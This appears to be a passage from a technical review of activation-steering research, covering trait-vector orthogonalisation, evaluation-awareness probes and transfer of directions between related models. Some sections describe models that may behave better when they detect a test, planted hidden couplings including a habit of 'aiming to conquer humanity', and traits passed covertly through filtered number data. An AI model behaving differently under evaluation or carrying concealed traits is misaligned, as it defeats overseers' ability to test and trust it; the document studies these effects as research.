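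*PERSONA* described its personality vectors as approximately orthogonal, so orthogonalising them would change little. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari and colleagues found much more overlap, with cosines of −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism and 0.68 between extraversion and openness. Of the ten pairs among the Big Five traits, only extraversion and conscientiousness were close to orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.04.

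The choice of texts could explain the disagreement. *PERSONA* used contrasting system prompts, whereas these directions come from dialogues labelled high or low on each trait, and a dialogue written to sound neurotic may well sound disagreeable too. Near-orthogonality in one set of extracted directions therefore can't be assumed to hold for personality traits in general.

In the same paper, Bhandari and colleagues report that making all five directions strictly orthogonal caused a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", though they give no figure. They ended up orthogonalising only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Three members of the group then studied the question systematically in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), comparing the original vectors with five orthogonalised or partly orthogonalised versions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct.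 The strictest was the symmetric method, which reduced every cosine to practically zero.

They steered each model towards and away from a trait, asked it questions from a personality inventory, and had a judge model rate the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The effect on a trait is the difference between the two average ratings. The table averages the results over the five steered traits, and its last two columns use the largest effect on any trait other than the steered one:

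| Model | Steered trait, original vectors | Steered trait, orthogonal vectors | Largest side effect, original | Largest side effect, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Side effects were as large as the intended effects before orthogonalisation and remained almost as large after it. With the orthogonal vectors, steering Llama towards openness raised openness by 2.9 points and extraversion by 3.0.

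Some of this spillover may come from the test. The ratings move in tenths of a point when the steered trait is openness, in ninths for agreeableness and in eighths for extraversion, which suggests that the judge rated all five traits on the same eight to ten answers, all to questions about the steered trait. An enthusiastic answer about trying new things can sound open, extraverted and agreeable at once. If the judge rates such answers this way, the traits overlap in its understanding, and changing the vectors would not remove that overlap.

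According to the abstract, strict orthogonalisation can weaken steering, but the table shows little sign of it. The choice of formula may explain the large drop in the earlier paper. With the symmetric method, the vectors kept 83–94% of their original signal, but one-sided subtraction removes more. Going by the published cosines, subtracting the other four traits from openness leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is only about 0.65.

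A Gram–Schmidt version reversed two traits, so that steering Llama "towards" conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points. An arbitrary sign from the software that computed the basis is a more likely cause than the order of subtraction, to which the paper attributes the damage. Subtracting a projection of length c from a unit vector can't reverse it, because the remainder's dot product with the original is 1 − c², which is never negative.

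Fluency fell under all five versions. For extraversion, the original vectors were rated 4.9 when steering up and 4.3 when steering down, while the lowest ratings among the five versions were 3.8 and 3.6, respectively. The researchers conclude that the removed component contains something the model needs to write well. That is plausible, but they took the original ratings from the earlier paper instead of measuring them again, so other differences between the experiments could explain part of the fall.

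### A second behaviour that survives projection

Personality traits overlap in ordinary language, so it is hard to say how much of the spillover comes from the model. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, avoided this problem by creating a link between two unrelated habits. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 invented documents about a fictional character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training, the model showed neither habit in ordinary use.

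They then extracted a steering vector for the first habit and added it. The first habit appeared in every answer, and the second often came with it. The same vector didn't bring out the second habit in a copy of the model that had never seen the documents. To rule out overlap between the vectors, they extracted a vector for the second habit at each layer, projected it out of the first, and steered again. The first habit still appeared in every answer, and the second was about as common as before:

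| Steered habit | Habit that came with it | Highest rate, raw vector | Highest rate, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

These are the highest rates in a sweep over layers and steering strengths, and the second habit appeared only in parts of that range. The most effective settings also shifted after projection. The evaluation used ten questions per habit, so a difference of ten percentage points is probably a single answer. The data are too coarse to show a modest reduction, but they show that projection did not remove the link.

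When Hahm and colleagues instructed the model to show the first habit, without using a vector, the second appeared in 45–56% of answers. The first habit seems to act as a cue for the rest of the character. An orthogonalised vector still produces the first habit, so it still cues the rest.

The experimenters planted this link deliberately, and links between ordinary traits may be weaker. But a researcher who projects out a second behaviour has to know which behaviour to look for. In another experiment, the model learned from one set of documents that A goes with B, and from another that B goes with C. Training it on A then brought out C, although no document mentioned A and C together.

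### Reported risk and actual risk

Two behaviours can also be nearly independent without any correction. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared how models describe their attitude to risk with how they gamble. They steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the models' answers to two questionnaires and their choices in two games, one involving turning over cards and the other inflating a balloon that may burst.

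Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person shifted the model's questionnaire answers well beyond the range of random vectors in 31 of 40 tests, but changed its gambling in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices in a game changed its gambling in all 16 tests but shifted its questionnaire answers only weakly. The two kinds of vector were nearly orthogonal before any orthogonalisation.

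To test whether the remaining overlap mattered, they projected the questionnaire vectors out of the gambling vectors and measured how much steering effect was left. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 92% of their effect. The effects were largely independent in this case, but orthogonalisation contributed very little to that independence.

Projection had a larger effect on vectors built from task instructions such as "Take maximum risks", which shifted both gambling and questionnaire answers. The researchers built twelve directions for surface features, including task wording, answer format and a preference for large quantities. After they projected out all twelve, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on gambling (95% interval 18–47%), while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. Most of the instruction vectors' apparent effect on risk-taking was therefore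 a push towards bigger numbers.

It is debatable whether the lost 68% is a nuisance, because asking for more cards is part of taking risks in the card game. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that these cues may express part of the intended policy. The result still shows how projection can reveal what a vector contains, which may be a better use of projection than making traits independent.

Removing directions one at a time also understated how much the questionnaire vectors overlapped. The vectors from risk descriptions kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers projected out one other family of questionnaire vectors, but 7% when they projected out all the other families together. Several directions can carry the same content, so subtracting a single "sycophancy direction" from a warmth vector may leave much of the sycophancy behind.

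The researchers also deleted the other directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, instead of editing the steering vector. With these directions deleted, the vectors from the model's own choices kept only 40% of their effect on gambling, and the vectors from risk descriptions kept 38% of their effect on the questionnaires. Removing a component from the steering vector therefore doesn't prevent later layers from producing and using that component. Deletion can also damage the model's ability to answer at all. Deleting the twelve surface features during the questionnaires eliminated the steering effect, but it also shifted the unsteered answers.

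The last experiment combined a gambling vector with a questionnaire vector. When the two pointed the same way, reported and actual risk moved together in 91% of cases. When one was reversed, they moved in opposite directions in 77%. It was harder to move them in opposite directions when the gambling vector, used alone, also shifted the questionnaire answers the same way. Projecting out the remaining geometric overlap before combining the vectors barely changed these rates, so the two behaviours are weakly linked by something other than the angle between the vectors.

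### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, where a model changes its answer because a user insists, from rational updating, where it changes its answer because the user has supplied good evidence. Suppressing unsupported yielding often damages rational updating. On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist pressure reduced unsupported yielding by 33 percentage points and rational updating by 49 to 54 points.

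The direction for each behaviour is the model's activations after a follow-up message minus its activations without one. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across four models and four datasets. Some of this overlap probably comes from the design, because both contrasts include the presence of a second message. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours also shared 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each, depending on the model. Steering along orthogonalised directions could therefore still affect the output through the same neurons.

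Ma and colleagues orthogonalised each direction against the original version of the other. This does not make the two results orthogonal to each other, because if the original cosine is c, the new one is −c. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) become (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1) after rescaling to unit length, and their cosine is −0.8. Each result is still orthogonal to the other's original direction, which is the more useful property for this purpose.

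They steered four models on TruthfulQA in 36 settings, varying where they intervened and the objective. They counted a setting as selective if unsupported yielding did not rise and rational updating improved both when the evidence came as a reference note and when the user presented it as a personal opinion. Orthogonalisation raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10. The count rose from 0 to 3 for Llama-3.2-3B, from 3 to 5 for Gemma-3-4B and from 0 to 1 for Qwen3-8B, but fell from 2 to 1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

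The gains are small and uneven. The one setting that worked for Qwen left yielding unchanged and raised updating by 1.3 points. Gemma's best result came from vectors that were not orthogonalised, which cut yielding by 10.3 points and raised the two updating scores by 6.2 and 9.9 points. Ma and colleagues present the best settings as an upper bound and describe the experiment as preliminary. I read it as weak evidence that orthogonalisation can help, since most settings failed with or without it.

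### What makes separation more likely

In these experiments, low initial overlap between two directions is the best predictor that their effects will be independent. Wealth-seeking was least sensitive to myopia, the trait whose vector was almost orthogonal to its own, and gambling and self-description separated without orthogonalisation. This limits the technique's usefulness, because it is least needed where the effects are most independent. When the initial cosine is 0.6 or more, some of the link between the effects will probably remain after the vectors are made orthogonal.

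What the shared component represents also matters. "Imagine" could be removed because an analogy doesn't need the word. Openness and extraversion may share enthusiasm, which a convincing answer for either trait needs, and subtracting it can make the text less fluent without making the behaviours distinct. One check is to steer with the removed component alone and read the output. If the output shows a recognisable part of the wanted trait, the subtraction is removing some of what the direction was meant to capture.

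Neither property replaces a behavioural test. The test needs separate prompts where the second behaviour could appear. It should compare the raw and orthogonalised vectors at strengths that change the first behaviour equally, because otherwise a weaker vector will look cleaner only because it has less effect. It should also steer both traits at once, in the same and in opposite directions, since nonlinear interactions may show up only then. The cosine-matched random direction described earlier should serve as a control.

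## Do the same prompts find comparable directions in different families?

Rerunning an extraction on each model gives each its own direction. Researchers can't use cosine similarity to compare directions from different families, but they can compare how well each direction works in its own model, as a probe or as a steering vector. They can also measure how several directions relate to one another inside each model and check whether the pattern recurs across models. Both comparisons require the same extraction in every model, which using the same prompts does not guarantee.

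### What has to match besides the prompts

Layer 14 is almost halfway through a 32-layer model but less than a third of the way through a 48-layer one, so researchers usually match layers by relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of 0.44 in advance, which is layer 14 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 in Gemma. At that depth, the probing AUROC averaged over their concepts was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

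Comparing steering across models at the same relative depth can still be misleading. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 models from five families towards concepts such as Paris. They counted a success only if the direction favoured words for Paris over words for a control such as Tokyo, the Tokyo direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. When they steered at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model with a fixed strength, the success rates in five Qwen3 models of increasing size were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. When they chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested on others, the rates were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and the chosen layer was about 80% of the way through every model.

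Choosing the best layer separately for each model can also be unreliable, because the best layer can be unstable. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes that detect whether a prompt comes from a test. Resampling the test items typically moved the best layer across 26% of the model's layers, and in the worst case across 83%. Choosing layers this way is therefore too imprecise to support Manek's claim that the best depth shifts with model size.

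The chat template, the layout that wraps system and user messages, also differs between families, so a probe that reads the last token may read a different token in each. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by using raw text with no template, although this takes chat models outside their training format. Gemma 2 has no slot for a system prompt, so Noël had to put the framing instruction in the user's message. Any difference between Gemma and the other families could therefore come from the layout.

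Layout alone can change a conclusion. Manek's released code contains two layouts and no record of which one produced the published scores. Noël compared the scores of four Qwen2.5 models with a baseline, the scores the same method gives when the labels within pairs are randomly swapped. One model beat this baseline by two standard deviations under one layout, and two other models did under the other.

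### Why a fraction of the activation's length is not enough

Activation scale hardly affects probes, because multiplying every activation by a constant leaves the AUROC unchanged, but scale matters a great deal for steering. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the typical length of an activation was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A steering vector of length 5 would be a large change in Llama and a negligible one in Gemma.

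*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the steering strength as a fraction of each activation's length to make strengths comparable across models. Sadeghi and Becker used the same rule but found that strengths still weren't comparable. A push of a tenth of the activation's length disturbed Gemma's predictions on neutral text about 100 times as much as the other two models' predictions, so they cut Gemma's strength tenfold.

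The variance within a class may explain this. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries with a variance of about 0.01 each, so they typically lie about 6 (√41) from their class average. Gemma's have 3,840 entries with a variance of 4,000 to 7,000 each, so they typically lie roughly 3,900 to 5,200 away. A push of a tenth of the activation's length is 1 in Llama, about a sixth of the typical distance, but 4,000 in Gemma, which is about the whole distance. Most of the length of a Gemma activation seems to be common to all texts, so the length is a poor guide to how far a push takes the activation from its normal range.

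Without any adjustment for scale, even models in one family are hard to compare. In raw units, Wu, Zhao and Chen found that steering grew steadily stronger from the 0.6- to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After they scaled the strength and chose the layer on separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant, though the interval (−0.11 to 0.73 per doubling of size) is consistent with a moderate rise. Steering also worked in all five of their models above 20 billion parameters, which came from four families. The effect was about five times as large in Gemma-2-27B as in Llama-70B, but they searched only a coarse grid of layers and strengths in these larger models, so they draw no conclusion from the difference.

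### Sixteen pairs in six models

Evaluation awareness means that a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, which worries researchers because the model could then behave better in tests than in deployment. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) ran the same 16 pairs of prompts through six models: two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI), Gemma 4 31B, and Nemotron 49B, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other from an AI evaluator.

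In each model, the mean difference at the prompt's last token was tested as a way to separate 100 real user messages from 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. Its AUROC was above 0.7 at every model's best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

Those best scores come from layer-by-layer AUROC curves that differ considerably between models. In the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, where the direction ranked the two classes in reverse order. Nemotron reached about 0.8 in its first few layers and then stayed near chance, whereas the other models peaked later.

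When its scores were averaged over all tokens, the Nemotron probe separated the classes from the middle layers onwards, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. That is as informative as an AUROC of 0.7 if we know to reverse the sign. Here the correct sign is hard to know, because a threshold set on two other benchmarks pointed the wrong way on MASK, so someone using the probe on new text would not know whether a high or a low score meant "test".

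The six results are also not fully independent, because every model received the same texts. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that user messages and MASK prompts differ in topic, style and length. These differences could raise all six scores. On the benchmark that Manek and others used for the same purpose, Noël separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993 using only word counts.

Steering also affected the models differently. Heidari and colleagues steered four of them towards the evaluation end of the direction, and a judge model rated from 0 to 3 how openly the answers mentioned a test. Ratings rose by at most about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B, where many settings produced empty answers.

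### Thirty-six framings of the same contrast

Noël tested how much a direction depends on the wording of the frame. Pairing six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use gave 36 directions in each of ten models from four families. All the directions were built on the same task texts. Directions from the same framing but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had a cosine of 0.37.

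The framing also changed which models seemed most aware of tests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the framing. It was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15. Which model was tested accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest came from how each model responded to each framing, so adding test items would not make the ranking reliable.

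In a separate analysis of seven models, family alone explained none of the variance, but the combination of family and framing explained 9.3%, so some framings suit some families better than others. A comparison based on a single framing could therefore find a difference between Llama and Gemma that another framing would reverse. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine framings, assuming the models differ as much as published scores imply. The exact shares are based on only four models, though two further series, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, showed the same qualitative pattern.

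### Readable in each model, but represented alike?

A concept's direction can score well in every model family even if the models represent the concept differently. Suppose the "test" direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction for formal writing in one model and 0.7 in another. Both probes could have an AUROC of 0.8 on well-matched texts, but the second would tend to mistake a customer's formal letter for a test. Scoring each model separately would not reveal this difference, so researchers have to compare how the directions relate to each other within each model.

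Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, did this for right and wrong answers in five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scaled every activation to length 1, subtracted the average activation on a question's wrong answers from the activation on its correct answer, and averaged the results over about 50 questions. The best layer was 56–70% of the way through each model. They built separate directions from ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology questions in MMLU (a collection of exam questions) and TruthfulQA. The table gives the size of the cosines between them, ignoring sign:

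| Model | Science and biology | Science and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | below 0.16 | below 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | below 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | at most 0.10 | at most 0.10 |

None of these cosines is close to 1, as they would be if a model had one general direction for correctness. The directions are nearly orthogonal in three models and overlap somewhat in Gemma and the larger Qwen. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the overlap grows with size in Qwen but not in Llama.

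However, the low cosines between science and biology are weak evidence of separate representations. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction improved accuracy on biology by 20 percentage points over the model's own answer probabilities, while the direction built from biology questions gave no improvement. MMLU has only 10 to 30 questions per subject for building a direction, so the biology direction was probably a noisy estimate. Noise lowers cosines, so if two samples of questions from the same subject gave directions with a cosine of 0.6, a true cosine of 0.5 between two subjects would appear as 0.3.

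The separation between science and truthfulness is more convincing. In the three smallest models, the science direction improved TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 points for a direction built from TruthfulQA itself. The gain was largest in Gemma, where the two directions overlapped most.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that what the contrast captures differs between families. They built a second direction by comparing correct answers with no answer. This direction mostly reflects the presence of an answer. At one depth in Llama-3.2-1B, it had a cosine of 0.99 with the correctness direction, so the two contrasts did not distinguish a right answer from any answer there. With the same questions and formulas, the two directions did not converge at any tested depth in Qwen or Gemma.

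### Two ways to build a vector for disclosure

The same prompts can produce directions built from different texts, because many methods average over responses that each model writes itself. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared such a direction with one built from fixed texts. They gave three models multiple-choice questions that included a cue towards a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and tried to steer the models to acknowledge the cue in their written reasoning (the chain of thought).

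One vector came from contrasting a model's own responses that mentioned the cue with those that did not. The other came from contrasting ready-made texts that mentioned the cue with ones that ignored it. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Steering reliably affected only Gemma-3 12B, where the share of MMLU answers acknowledging the cue rose from 62% to 89%. Vectors for different cues also aligned consistently only in that model, where three of the four had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another.

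Only Gemma-3 12B appeared to have a single direction for disclosing influences. The smaller Gemma did not, so this can't be a difference between families. The choice of layer may explain it, because the researchers used whichever layer gave the best probe. For the comparison of the two methods, that was layer 3 in the smaller Gemma, 9 in Qwen and 15 in Gemma-3 12B. The researchers note that the vectors that failed to align with the others across cues and datasets mostly came from very early layers.

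With the ready-made-text vectors rebuilt at one middle layer in each model, the average cosine between cues was 0.88 in both Gemma models and 0.71 in Qwen. On this evidence, all three models look similar. However, the ready-made texts may share phrasing across cues, which would raise the cosines in any model. A fairer test would compare the two methods again at matched depths.

The researchers also optimised vectors to make the model acknowledge the cue. These were almost orthogonal to both mean differences in all three models (absolute cosines of at most 0.04), yet they steered Gemma-3 12B about as well.

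### Comparing hundreds of roles at once

*The Assistant Axis* gives stronger evidence that directions are similar across models, because it compares a whole pattern instead of two or three cosines. It prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as bard and reviewer, and averaged each model's activations over its responses in each role to get one vector per role. It then found the main axes along which these vectors vary in each model.

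For each model, they computed the cosine between every role vector and each axis, then correlated these lists of cosines between models. This requires no map between activation spaces, because the lists cover the same roles. On the first axis, which runs from fantastical characters to roles like evaluator and consultant, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. On the third, it fell to 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's axis was nearly unrelated to both.

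The agreement on the first axis is hard to attribute to chance, though some of it may come from prose style, since a bard and a consultant write differently in any model. The disagreement on the later axes may be overstated because the comparison matches axes by rank. If roles vary slightly more along one axis in Gemma and along another in Qwen, the same two axes could appear in a different order.

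## Does a direction survive from a base model to the models trained from it?

A vector reused within a lineage usually keeps part of its effect, often about a third, and occasionally nearly all of it or none.

A direction found in a base model can be reused in models trained from it because further training leaves the activation space largely in place. If training rotated the whole space, all the layers would have to change in step to keep the model working, and nothing in training rewards that. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained from Llama 2, with those of two LLaVA models trained from Vicuna to answer questions about images. The weights of the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, differed by an average norm of about 0.03, compared with about 1.01 between Vicuna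 and the unrelated Mistral-7B.

Even small weight changes can move a particular direction. Their effects accumulate from layer to layer, and developers aim post-training at many of the behaviours that researchers like to extract directions for, such as politeness and agreement.

### The angle between base and chat versions

Xu reran one extraction in seven base models and their chat versions, using the direction for explaining by analogy whose "Imagine" component needed subtracting earlier. The cosine within each pair depends heavily on which layers go into the comparison:

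| Base and chat pair | Best of all layer pairs | Each model's own best steering layer | Same layer in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.66 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Xu concludes from the best pairs that training preserved the direction in Qwen and reorganised it in Gemma. The same-layer column does not support that, because two of the three Gemma models score higher there than every Qwen model. The best-pair figure is the largest of several thousand cosines (64 × 64 = 4,096 for the 32-billion-parameter model), and Xu does not report which layers it comes from. It could come from the first few layers, where a cosine of 0.95 would be unremarkable because only a few layers'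 changes have accumulated.

The other two columns also have problems. The same-layer comparison uses the layer where steering works best in the chat model, so it would understate the agreement if training had moved the concept to a different depth. The best steering layer in Qwen-2.5-32B is layer 45 before chat training and layer 25 after it. Steering worked at no layer in the Gemma base models, so their "best" layers, between 0 and 5, are close to arbitrary. Cosines at every layer, reported alongside the cosine between directions from two halves of the prompts in a single model, would be easier to interpret than any of the three columns.

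Xu also steered each model with its own vector and rated the answers from 1 to 5. The Gemma base models scored 1.4 to 1.9 and their chat versions 3.5 to 3.9, while the Qwen base models scored 2.6 to 3.1, close to their chat versions. Xu attributes the difference to Qwen's developers mixing instruction data into pretraining, which made the direction usable before any chat training.

The rating makes this hard to judge. It is the harmonic mean of scores for analogy, fluency and following the instruction, and the Gemma base models scored about 1.2 for following the instruction whatever Xu did. Perfect scores of 5 on the other two would still give a rating of only 3/(1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2), or about 2.4. Xu accepts that the Gemma results cannot fully distinguish a direction that has no effect from a model that does not follow instructions.

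Xu interprets small values of the second measure, how much steering changes the predicted next words, in opposite ways. Xu takes a change of at most 0.018 in the Gemma-2-9B base model as a sign that the vector is disconnected from the output, but a change of only 0.004 in the chat version of Qwen-2.5-32B as a sign that the connection already exists.

### Moving reasoning vectors between relatives

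Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested reuse directly by swapping vectors among the base, chat and maths versions of a model, although these vectors do not come from contrastive pairs. They added a vector of zeros at every layer, froze the model's weights, and trained only the vectors by reinforcement learning to produce correct answers to maths problems.

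They report the share of the gain from a model's own vectors that borrowed vectors also produce. If a model solves 20% of problems without vectors, 40% with its own and 30% with borrowed ones, the share is 0.5. A negative share means the model solved fewer problems with borrowed vectors than with none.

| Receiving model | Vectors from base | Vectors from chat | Vectors from maths |
|---|---|---|---|
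| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.74 | – | – |

The median share is 0.34, and half of the fourteen shares lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In all three lineages, shares were higher for vectors moved from base to chat than for vectors moved from chat to base. A plausible reason is that the chat model still has most of what the base model had, whereas a vector trained in the chat model can depend on behaviour that the base model lacks. But there are only three comparisons, and a share becomes unstable when the receiving model's own vectors produce little gain.

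Some of what transfers may have little to do with reasoning. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 11.7% on six maths benchmarks when it sampled words from its own probabilities, and 21.5% when it always took the likeliest word. Its own vectors raised the sampled score to 25.8%. Vectors that only made the output less random could therefore account for about 70% of that gain. The same calculation gives 37% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

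Some of the effect also comes from the model's opening words. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt instead gave about three-quarters of the vector's gain. A preference for an opening word should transfer easily between related models that score words in nearly the same way.

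### Sharing a family is not enough

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied how a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. A teacher model with a system prompt about loving cats writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out anything connected with cats and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, and this student comes to prefer cats. They trace most of the effect to a single vector. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

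The effect did not extend to students outside the teacher's lineage, even those from the same model family. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was both teacher and student, the student named cats as its favourite animal in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0% before training. Students of four other sizes from the Qwen2.5 family, trained on the same numbers, ended between 3.7 points below and 0.7 points above their starting rates.

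Blank and colleagues also compared OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with OLMo-3-7B-Think, which share a base model. For ten traits, they measured how much steering a model with its own vector reduced its loss (its average error in predicting the next token) on text written by a model with the trait. Steering Instruct cut the loss by 61.3% on Instruct's own text and by 57.3% on Think's. On filtered number sequences, steering reduced the loss by less, but it did so in every combination. OLMo's vectors raised the loss on Qwen's number sequences and did not reduce it on Qwen's ordinary text.

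This is weaker evidence than reuse, because each model kept its own vector and only the text changed. Two related models that write about cats in similar ways would produce this result on ordinary text even if their vectors differed. The results on numbers are more informative because the numbers contain nothing about the trait, but the gain within the lineage was modest there.

### Truth-related heads

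Choi and colleagues also examined whether the same attention heads track truth in a base model and the models trained from it. A 7-billion-parameter model like Vicuna has about a thousand heads. They trained a probe on each head's output at the last token of an answer to distinguish answers that fit a given context from invented ones. They call the probe's validation accuracy the head's truth score, and they correlated these scores between models.

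In the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 lineages, the base language model's head scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 with those of its image-reading descendants. When the experimenters probed Vicuna and its descendants with different datasets, the correlation was still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and Mistral, it was 0.04 to 0.08. The comparison matches heads by position, for example the seventh head of layer 12 in both models. Position means little across separate pretraining runs, so a near-zero correlation is expected even if Mistral has equally good truth heads at other positions.

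Also, a truth score measures only how well a head separates the answers, so two models could both score 80% at the same head even if their probes were orthogonal. The high correlations are good evidence that the location of truth-related information survives further training, but only indirect evidence that its direction does.

A base model's truth scores can also be used to adjust the models trained from it. Choi and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a factor that rises with its truth score. Scores from the base model raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct from 87.6% to 88.1% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object appears in a picture. The model's own scores did no better. In LLaVA-1.5, its base model's scores lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 86.7%, though random factors lowered it further.

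They then tested whether the two unrelated models hold the same information in rotated form. They arranged each model's probes in a matrix X with one row per head, centred and normalised it, and looked for the rotation R that best turns Vicuna's matrix into Mistral's. This is an orthogonal Procrustes fit:

X_AᵀX_B = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits the product into two rotations, U and Vᵀ, and a diagonal matrix Σ that the fit discards. When one model's probes were run on the other model's heads, their accuracies correlated with the second model's own truth scores at 0.10 before rotation and 0.31 after.

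The test is too weak to support the inference by Choi and colleagues that misaligned coordinates largely explain the weak correlation between families. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the scores. They also fitted the rotation to probes already trained on truth labels in both models, so the fitting itself may produce some of the agreement. They compared the rotated probes with unrotated ones, but fitting a rotation to the same probes with the heads shuffled would show how much of the rise in correlation comes from fitting alone.

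### A trait passed down ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the number-sequence experiment ten times in a row. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had each write number sequences. For each, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, then used the number sequences it wrote to train the next fresh copy.

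To track the trait inside the models, they measured the average shift in activations from the original model to each owl-loving teacher on twenty prompts about choosing an animal. They scored each chain along a direction built from the other two chains' teachers. Each teacher's shift had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.975 with the direction from the other two. Separate rounds of training from the same weights can therefore move a model in almost the same direction, at least when the training examples come from the same small pool, as they did here.

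The share of answers that mentioned an owl fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. The internal shift shrank more slowly, and at layer 24 the tenth generation's shift was still about 58% as large as its teacher's.

The gap widened when Vo and colleagues replaced the default system prompt, used throughout training, with an empty one. None of the tenth generation's 180 answers then mentioned an owl, yet the shift was still 26–29% of the teacher's. When they added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model, also under the empty prompt, 19% of its answers named an owl. The shift from a control chain with no owl-loving teacher produced no owl answers. A direction can therefore persist in a model whose behaviour gives no sign of it, and still work when added to the original model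 at full strength.

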